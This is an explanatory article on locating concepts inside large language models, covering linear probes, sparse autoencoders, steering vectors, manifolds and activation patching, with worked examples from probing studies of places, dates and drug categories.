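# Locating concepts inside large language models with probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and manifolds

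## How a language model holds information, and what it means to locate a concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. To make its prediction, the model computes long lists of numbers. These lists must contain whatever the model has picked up about the text, such as that a word names a city, that the month is March, or that a drug is an antibiotic. Engineers choose the training procedure, but training determines what the numbers represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they represent after training, by studying a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Locating a concept is one of the field's basic tasks.

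The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" loosely to mean any distinct unit of information that recurs in different contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Concepts might also include units that people have no name for, but most research focuses on the ones people can name.

### From text to numbers

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it uses these scores to predict the next token.

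The layers do not overwrite the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a "residual stream", a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output:

vector after layer 20 = vector after layer 19 + attention output + MLP output

A token's vector after layer 20 is its starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer an activation.

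The two outputs in the sum come from the two parts of a layer, attention and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention carries information between tokens. It has several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and the ones before it, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's vector. The MLP block applies the same calculation to each token separately. It expands the token's vector into a longer list, passes that list through a simple non-linear function, and shrinks it back. According to Barez and colleagues, much of the transformation of information and retrieval of facts happens in MLP blocks.

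Attention moves information between tokens, so the activation at a token can hold a lot of information unrelated to that token. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fed models such as Qwen3-8B sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef." and trained linear probes on only the full stop's activation. Linear probes are linear classifiers or regressions that predict a label from activations. The probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. A full stop has no subject of its own, so earlier layers must have moved the information there.

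### A layer, a token position and a direction

So "where is the concept?" has three possible answers, and a complete one gives all of them.

One is the layer. Information that a probe can barely find in the first few layers may be easy to find in the middle layers and less so in the last ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for sentiment and political perspective, among others. Another is the token position, meaning the token at which a researcher reads or changes the activation. In the example above, it was the full stop.

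The last is a place inside the activation itself. If each number is a coordinate, a list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a concept may correspond to a direction or region in this activation space. Concepts mostly don't match single coordinates, with number 17 for cats and number 18 for chairs. In the residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues point out, single coordinates have no special standing, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding calculations to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The coordinates inside MLP blocks, called neurons, do have a special standing, but many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

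Even with layer, position and direction fixed, the result depends on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues retell a case from 2023, in which Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but they distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth layer. The model represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about how a model represents a concept is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place within it, the exact concept and the dataset.

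A concept found in one part of a model may also be held elsewhere in it. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that other structures in the same model may carry refusal too.

### Readable, used, and in what shape

Studies that locate concepts ask different things, and a good answer to one is easily taken for an answer to another.

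A concept is decodable if an outside tool can read it out of the activations. Lee and colleagues make this precise by defining a concept as linearly readable at a given place, over a given dataset, if some fixed matrix *W* and fixed vector *b* exist such that *W* × activation + *b* predicts the concept with an average error below a stated tolerance.

To find out whether the model itself uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes in the way expected for that concept. If it does, the information is causally used. The standard test is activation patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another, lets the calculation continue, and checks whether the output changes accordingly.

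How well a probe can read information from an activation does not always match how much that activation affects the model's output. The clearest demonstration uses images rather than text. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. In the middle layers, probes got little information about the total count from the image patches that contained a shape. Yet copying the activation of one such patch from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's count from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on the same patches were more than 90 per cent accurate, but copying the activations did not change the count. Huang and Chang suggest that attention has stopped collecting information from those patches by then, though they call this explanation preliminary. The test was small, with only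 20 pairs of artificial images.

Similar gaps appear in language models. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses questions about cause and effect to compare how often a probe recovers the answer that the evidence supports with how often the model's own "yes" or "no" matches that answer. The difference between the two accuracies measures information that is present but does not reach the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the components most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. A high probe score is therefore a reason to run an intervention, which is still needed to show that the model uses the information.

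Many concepts have more than two values, such as the months or the years of a century, and the remaining question is what shape their activations form. They may lie along a line, around a loop or in no order at all. The shape matters because anyone who wants to shift a model from "March" to "June" by editing its activations needs to know what lies between the two.

### Concepts as directions

The most common assumption about shape is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), each concept has a fixed direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation could score highly on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak" at once.

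A toy model with three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the direction for "cat" be (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the direction for "happy" be (0, 1, 0). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the activation

2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.2, 1, 1.6).

We can read a concept's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the coordinates in pairs and adding the results. For cat this gives 1.2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2, and for happy it gives 1. Both results match the original strengths exactly because the two directions are at right angles.

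The best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best one for changing it, even in a model where everything is perfectly linear. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector with which a model stores a concept from the vector that reads it best. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with cat stored along (1, 0) and happy along (0.6, 0.8). A happy text with no cat in it has a dot product of 0.6 with the cat direction, which is a false alarm. If we read with (1, −0.75) instead, happy contributes 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and cat still contributes 1. But (1, −0.75) would be a poor vector to *add* to an activation to make a text more cat-like, because in terms of the stored directions it raises cat by about 1.56 and also lowers happy by about 0.94.

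A more basic weakness of a plain sum is that it loses order. Zhang and McCoy point out that adding vectors for the digits 2, 1 and 7 gives the same total for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. Each pairing of digit and position could have its own vector, but natural language has far too many pairings of words and grammatical slots for this to work. Zhang and McCoy instead build the vector for each pairing systematically from one vector for the content and one for the slot. This scheme fits small sequence-copying networks almost perfectly. In large language models, it accounts for more than 60 per cent of the variation in activations at full stops, leaving a fair amount unexplained.

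Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which *all* the concepts a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which *some* are. The strong version already has counterexamples. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a concept that isn't a direction was not among the "some", and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. It is still possible to test whether a particular concept is a direction.

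### More concepts than dimensions

In a space of 4,000 dimensions, at most 4,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another. A model that writes fluent text about nearly anything presumably has to represent more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles.

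Two dimensions are enough to see the cost. Place three concepts A, B and C in a plane, evenly spread like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. When only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The two false readings are negative, so a function that sets negative numbers to zero, as neural networks often use, removes them and leaves the correct answer. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are present at strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), and all three read 0. Researchers call this leakage between directions interference, and it is tolerable only if few concepts are present at the same time.

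Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress made-up features into a few dimensions and then recover them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were present most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When all five mattered equally and each was present only 5 per cent of the time, the network kept them all, arranged as a regular pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition does arise in neural networks. The researchers consider it very unclear how far this carries over to full-sized language models.

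A language model can have room for many more concepts than it has dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that if no more than *k* concepts are present at once, a number of dimensions on the order of *k*² × log *m* is enough to store *m* concepts and read each one with a dot product. Because *m* appears only inside the logarithm, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions when *k* is fixed. Doubling *k* raises the number of dimensions roughly fourfold.

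### Values on a curve

A direction suits a concept that varies in degree, such as happiness. It suits the days of the week less well, because they form a cycle, with Monday following Sunday.

Take seven points at equal distances around a circle of radius 1:

| Day | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
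| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Each point stands for a centroid, the average activation for one value of the concept. Every day is now 0.87 away from both of its neighbours, including Sunday from Monday, which is impossible on a straight line. The dot product with the single direction (1, 0) is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't distinguish them. Identifying each day takes two coordinates, which are related because the points lie on a circle. A curve or surface like this, on which the values of a concept lie in order, is a manifold. Lee and colleagues list studies that found circles for weekdays and months in real language models, and a spiral for numbers in addition problems.

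The curve matters most when somebody tries to move an activation along it. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday on a straight line is (0.05, 0.22), which is inside the circle and far from every day. The route along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example. Goodfire's researchers trained a small model on pictures of a simulated car in a valley and found that the activations for the car's position formed a curved string. When they moved an activation along the string, the car in the predicted picture rolled smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line, the picture became garbled, or the car jumped to a distant spot where the line crossed the string again.

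A circle counts against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis if "day of the week" is one concept. But as Elhage and colleagues note, whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the concepts to be, and each of the two coordinates above is a valid direction on its own. That part of the argument is mostly about definitions, but the garbled pictures are harder to dismiss.

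### The tools

Researchers mainly use five tools to locate concepts: linear probes, activation patching, sparse autoencoders (SAEs), steering vectors and manifold fitting. An SAE is a small network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Researchers add a steering vector to activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. The vector is often a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it. Manifold fitting draws a curve or surface through the activations for a concept's values.

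| Tool | What it takes in | What it gives out | Which question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, with a label for each | A direction, and a score for its predictions on new examples | Whether the concept is readable |
| Activation patching | Two runs of the model on different inputs | The change in output after the swap, for each layer and token position | Whether the model uses what is stored there |
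| Sparse autoencoder | A large number of activations without labels | A dictionary of features, and the strength of each on every token | Whether the concept is readable; use only if a researcher also changes a feature and checks the output |
| Steering vector | Activations with and without the concept | A vector to add, and the change in behaviour that follows | Whether the direction affects the output, which is weaker than showing that the model normally relies on it |
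| Manifold fitting | Activations or centroids for each value of the concept | A curve or surface through them | What shape the values form; use only if a researcher also moves activations along it |

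## Places and years: reading a concept with a linear probe

The linear probe is the simplest of the five tools and usually the first that researchers try. In one of its best-known uses, *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) recovered a recognisable map of the world from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released that year.

### How to build a probe

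Suppose we want to know whether a model represents the latitude of places. We need several thousand place names, each with its true latitude, and we set some aside for testing. Then we choose a token position and a layer. If a name spans several tokens, researchers usually choose the last one, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the earlier parts of the name can't contain information about the rest. The best layer is hard to guess, so researchers often fit a separate probe at each one.

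Next we run every training name through the model and save the activation at the chosen point in the model. With *n* names and *d* numbers per activation, this gives a table *A* with *n* rows and *d* columns. The true latitudes form a column *y*.

The probe itself is a list of weights *w*, one for each number in the activation. Its prediction for a place is the dot product of *w* with that place's activation, usually plus a constant. For a numerical label such as latitude, the standard method is ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise

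‖*y* − *Aw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²

The first term is the total squared error on the training names. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a penalty λ. This problem has an exact solution:

*w* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*y*

Here *A*ᵀ is *A* with rows and columns exchanged, and *I* is the identity matrix. If each activation were a single number, the weight would be the sum of activation × label, divided by the sum of squared activations plus λ. For two examples with activations 1 and 2 and labels 10 and 20, setting λ = 0 gives a weight of 50/5 = 10, which fits both labels exactly. Setting λ = 5 lowers the weight to 50/10 = 5, so the predictions are 5 and 10 instead of 10 and 20.

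An activation in the smallest Llama-2 model has 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit accidental patterns in the training names that don't hold for other names. The penalty limits this by making the probe fit the training data less closely. Researchers choose λ by holding out some of the training data and checking which value gives the best predictions on it.

For a yes-or-no label, such as whether a drug is an antibiotic, the standard method is logistic regression:

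probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *h* is the activation and *b* is a constant. A score *w*·*h* + *b* of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. Training picks the *w* and *b* that make the true labels most probable. With more than two classes, the probe computes one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

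Finally, we test the probe on the names we set aside. For numerical labels, the usual measure is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse has a negative score.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names, three with locations and three with dates. They ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and six smaller Pythia models. They saved the residual stream at the last token of the name and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. The table gives R² on held-out names for the probes 60 per cent of the way through the layers.

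| Dataset | What the probe predicts | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Latitude and longitude | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| US places | Latitude and longitude | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | Latitude and longitude | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | Release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
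| News headlines | Publication date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

R² rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better. Llama-2 also did much better than Pythia, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

A small neural network with 256 hidden neurons replaced the linear probe to test whether the information was stored linearly. If the model stored coordinates nonlinearly, the network should have predicted them much better than the linear probe did. It hardly helped. For world places in the 70B model, R² rose from 0.911 to 0.926, and for New York City it fell.

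Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving its name made almost no difference to the probe's scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them. For headlines, probing a full stop added at the end worked better than probing the last word. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as a sign that full stops hold some summary of the sentences they end.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most important objection themselves. If the model had a separate direction for each country but no representation of latitude, a probe could still multiply the France direction by 47, the Kenya direction by 0, and so on. This would put every place at the centre of its country. The result would look like a map, but the geography would have come from the labels used to train the probe.

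The researchers trained probes on data that left out one country, then used them to predict the locations of places in that country. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location, so a perfect score is 0 and random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70B model, the average error was 0.071 when the country was in the training data and 0.164 when it was missing, which is still far better than random guessing. The probes tended to place missing countries in the right direction from the middle of the map, but in the wrong spot. For missing New York boroughs, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not much better than random guessing.

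The probes generalized better for dates than for places. Leaving a whole century of historical figures out of the training data raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, though this is an easier test because most centuries still have neighbours on both sides in the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark call the held-out results "weak evidence" that the model itself represents space and time, because the model could also have directions for regions that don't follow national borders.

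Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found several that tracked location or date across different kinds of names. The activity of one neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and set this neuron's activity to a range of values. For all three works they tried (a song, a film and a book), changing the activity could change the next token, and therefore the decade. This was the study's most direct evidence that the model uses such information, but it rests on a handful of neurons and very few prompts.

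### Control tasks

A probe learns from labels, so a flexible one may learn the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much this happens. Their main example was reading part of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model. A probe could label "dog" correctly because the activation contains information about grammar, or because the probe identifies the word and has memorised its label, "noun".

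In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it everywhere. "Dog" might become an adverb and "quickly" a noun. The model has no reason to represent these made-up labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
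|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task. But the neural network probe can memorise almost any set of labels, so its score of 97.3 per cent is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is the main argument for keeping probes linear.

Selectivity can also change which layer appears to hold a concept. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorising.

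High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe scored well by memorising individual words. The probe may still be reading another property that correlates with the label, and the model may not use the information at all. Selectivity is also poorly suited to the study of places. A probe can learn a control task only for words that occur in both the training and the test data, but most place names occur once. If we gave each name random coordinates, even a very flexible probe would fail on held-out names and so pass the control.

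Others have criticised the control task itself. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), object that it gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, though in real text the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best possible model for such a task only needs to memorise labels, so the task doesn't much resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model with prompts scored 74 per cent on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that the activations don't encode the random labels and that the probe must therefore learn them itself. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), replace accuracy with the number of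 bits needed to transmit the labels to somebody who has the activations. This measure gives a worse score to a probe that needs a lot of effort to reach its accuracy, and it doesn't require a separate control task.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5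 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### What a name gives away

For places, the more serious worry is that the probe may be picking up a property correlated with location, because many names reveal roughly where a place is. The dataset contains strings such as "Iowa's Dallas County", and even when a name doesn't include the state, its spelling often hints at the language and so at the region.

Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far spelling alone can go. Garg counted the runs of two to four characters in each name and trained regressions on those counts, without any language model. The R² of the best one is a floor. The score that matters is then how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect 1 the probe closes. For world places in the 70B model, this is

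(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

| Dataset | Spelling alone (R²) | Share of gap closed, 7B | Share of gap closed, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The results for the world and the US hold up fairly well on this test, but the New York City result does not. Gurnee and Tegmark had noted that the largest model did best on New York, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. But names in the New York data often contain boroughs and numbers, and the 70B model's score is within the margin of error of what spelling alone achieves. A better method of reading the spelling could also raise the spelling floors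 for all three datasets.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made a tougher comparison, with static word vectors. This older technique gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in, based on which other words tend to appear near it. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so their names tend to appear near similar words. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57. Barenholtz also repeated the original experiment on Llama-2-7B and got 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, almost exactly the published figures.

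The language model is clearly better, but Barenholtz found that a high R² on this dataset mostly reflects getting the country right. A predictor that always outputs the average location for a place's country reaches an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.35. The dates for historical figures cover nearly 2,800 years, so placing somebody in the right century is enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within centuries, the correlation between predicted and true dates was even lower, at 0.12.

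Some of the model's remaining advantage comes from identifying which Paris or which Henry a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which keep people and places with the same name apart. These reached 0.80 for year of death, statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's 0.82 on the same names. For coordinates they reached 0.79, against about 0.9 for the model. The model's median error was about 760 km, compared with 2,450 km for the article vectors. The comparison somewhat favours the static vectors, because each name is already matched to the right article and the vectors come from the same encyclopaedia as the dataset.

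Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict. R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but a new probe trained on what was left ordered places *within* countries better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The model therefore does represent some geography within countries, but an ordinary ridge probe, which gets nearly all of its score from sorting countries, picks up only part of it.

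It is still unclear whether this amounts to a single map of the world. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation, including Llama-2-7B's, did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. He tested no larger model, so current ones might do better. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained a model on descriptions of how nearby places relate to one another. A probe recovered the absolute coordinates of held-out places, which suggests that the model had combined the local facts into a global layout. But the probe was a neural network trained on the coordinates of 90 per cent of the places, so it may have done some of the combining itself. The same caution applies to *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a neural-network probe on models tuned to locate places from descriptions.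 In those models, the later layers were the most precise, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that precision levelled off about halfway through the layers.

### Maps, globes and the spacing of years

A probe trained to predict latitude and longitude will output latitude and longitude, whatever coordinates the model uses. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post, instead trained linear probes to predict each landmark's position in three dimensions, and the predicted positions formed a globe. Llama-2's activations can support both a flat map and a globe, so a good fit to one doesn't establish that the model uses it. The difference matters at the map's edges, because 179° east and 179° west are far apart on a flat map but close together on Earth. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) tested for this in embeddings, the vectors that some models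 produce to represent a piece of text, and found signs that they may encode longitude as a loop.

A ridge probe for dates has a similar problem because it treats the step from 1020 to 1030 as equal to the step from 2010 to 2020. *The Other Mind* (2025) challenges this assumption. It asked models to rate how similar two years are, and trained linear probes on about 500,000 such pairs. The probes predicted three candidate distances: one on a logarithmic scale, one based on how the digits differ, and one based on a reference year. *Time Travel Engine* (2026) describes a 2025 finding as logarithmic compression around a reference point, with years packed more closely together far from that point. Other studies cited by Goodfire find years arranged along smooth curves.

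### From reading to use

None of the controls so far can show that the model uses the information a probe reads. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations for city names along the directions that probes had found for latitude and longitude. Pushing them away from the correct location made the model much worse at naming the country a city is in. The paper objects that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the truth, when a model trained to predict text should be judged by the probability it assigns to each answer. A simpler worry is that a large enough push in many other directions might also damage the answers.

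A stronger test tries to make the model give a particular wrong answer. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) did this in Llama-2-7B with the release years of songs, films and books. The researchers added a vector for a chosen year to the activation and measured how often the model completed the prompt with a year within two years of the target. They report that this shifted the model's answers and that its completions remained sensible, except when the target was in the 1950s. This is much better evidence for Gurnee and Tegmark's claim about dates than a few neurons.

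Even a successful intervention can leave it unclear which concept the researcher has found. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) searched the residual stream of the model OLMo2-7B for a small set of directions that represents the year in a prompt. Swapping the contents of those directions between prompts with different years changed the verb tense that the model predicted, so the model uses them. The swap failed with phrases that contain no year, such as "In summary there". But in early layers it worked more than 90 per cent of the time with four-digit numbers unrelated to dates, so the directions there seem to respond to anything that looks like a year.

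## Drug categories: tracing a concept by swapping activations

Activation patching, in its basic form, copies whole activations between runs of a model. The swaps that tested OLMo2-7B's directions for the year are a refined form of it. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Khwaja, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to look for groups of drugs, such as vasoconstrictors, which narrow the blood vessels. The study's design is simple enough to show each step of the method, but its results don't fully support some of its conclusions.

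### Three runs

Khwaja and colleagues took compounds and their known effects from US National Library of Medicine lists and turned them into questions with two possible answers. Many drugs belong to the same group, so an open question would have had no single right answer.

One question asks which compound belongs to the group "vasoconstrictor agents". The options are (A) ergotamine, a migraine drug, and (B) araldite, an epoxy resin, so the right answer is A. A second question has the same options but asks about "bronchoconstrictor agents", which narrow the airways. Now the right answer is B. Patching uses this pair in three runs:

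1. In the clean run, the model reads the vasoconstrictor question, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, the model reads the bronchoconstrictor question.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the bronchoconstrictor question again, but at one layer and token position the researcher overwrites the activation with the one from the clean run. The later layers then calculate as usual.

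If the answer moves from B towards A, the copied activation contained information that the model uses to tell the two questions apart. Repeating the patched run for every layer and position shows where that information matters.

The method only makes sense for questions the model can answer, so Khwaja and colleagues first measured how accurately five models answered the questions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

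| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioGPT | 0.60 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.92 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.86 |

They then patched the two most accurate models, OpenBioLLM-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are 32-layer Llama models, and OpenBioLLM has extra training on biomedical text.

### Scoring a patch

A logit is the model's score for a possible next token, before conversion to a probability. The logit difference is the logit for A minus the logit for B. It is positive when the model prefers A. The effect of a patch is then

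effect = (patched − counterfactual) / (clean − counterfactual)

where each word stands for the logit difference in that run. Suppose the difference is +4 in the clean run, −3 in the counterfactual run and +2 in the patched run. The effect is

(2 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5/7 ≈ 0.71

so the patch restored about 71 per cent of the gap. A patch that does nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1.

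If A and B are the only possible answers, the three logit differences correspond to probabilities for A of 98, 5 and 88 per cent, and the same calculation with these probabilities gives a larger effect of 0.89. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so the same change in the logits can change the probability by a large or small amount depending on where it starts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer logit differences for this reason. The logits follow the layers' additions to the residual stream fairly directly.

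Logit differences can still mislead. A patch that simply damages the model, so that it prefers neither A nor B, gives a logit difference of 0. In the example above, this counts as an effect of 3/7, or 0.43, although the patch carried no information about vasoconstrictors. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching in unrelated activations to see how large an effect they have.

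The effect can also be far above 1. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) uses the same formula for questions about drug doses and reports an effect of 7.33 ± 12.29 at the best layer of Qwen-32B. The formula can produce values like this when the clean and counterfactual runs hardly differ, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

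### Why the early layers matter

When Khwaja and colleagues patched the residual stream, they found an effect at the tokens of the drug group's name in the first ten layers. The effect was largest at tokens in the middle of the name. They conclude that early layers are key to storing knowledge of drug groups.

Much of this early effect follows from the experiment's design. The two questions differ only in the group's name, and before the first layer, a token's activation in a Llama model is just the starting vector for that token. If we copied the starting vectors for the whole name into the counterfactual run, the model would receive the clean question, so the effect would be 1 regardless of which layers store information about drugs. Copying one token at a time restores only part of the name, but before the first layer this is still equivalent to editing the question's text.

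The later fading of the effect is more informative. If restoring a token of the name no longer changes the answer after about layer 10, later layers probably no longer use that token to identify the group. Presumably attention has already carried the information to later tokens, such as the answer options. The fading therefore shows at which layer the information leaves the name, but not where the model works out what a vasoconstrictor is.

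The fading may also occur because several tokens of the name each carry the group by layer 10, so restoring one leaves the others carrying a conflicting group. Patching the whole name at once at each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of one prompt about which country Angela Merkel leads and another about which country Joe Biden leads. Patching between them finds the parts of the model that handle the person. It misses the parts that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. In the drug study, both questions mention ergotamine and araldite, so the experiment mainly traces which group the question is about. To trace the model's information about ergotamine, we would keep the group fixed and swap the drug.

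The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Khwaja and colleagues write that patching tests both necessity and sufficiency, but they only copied clean activations into the counterfactual run, which tests sufficiency. Copying counterfactual activations into the clean run tests necessity, or whether the model needs an activation to keep its answer. The two tests can give very different results. If an answer requires two pieces of information, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does nothing. If either piece is enough on its own, restoring one brings back the answer, and corrupting one has no effect.

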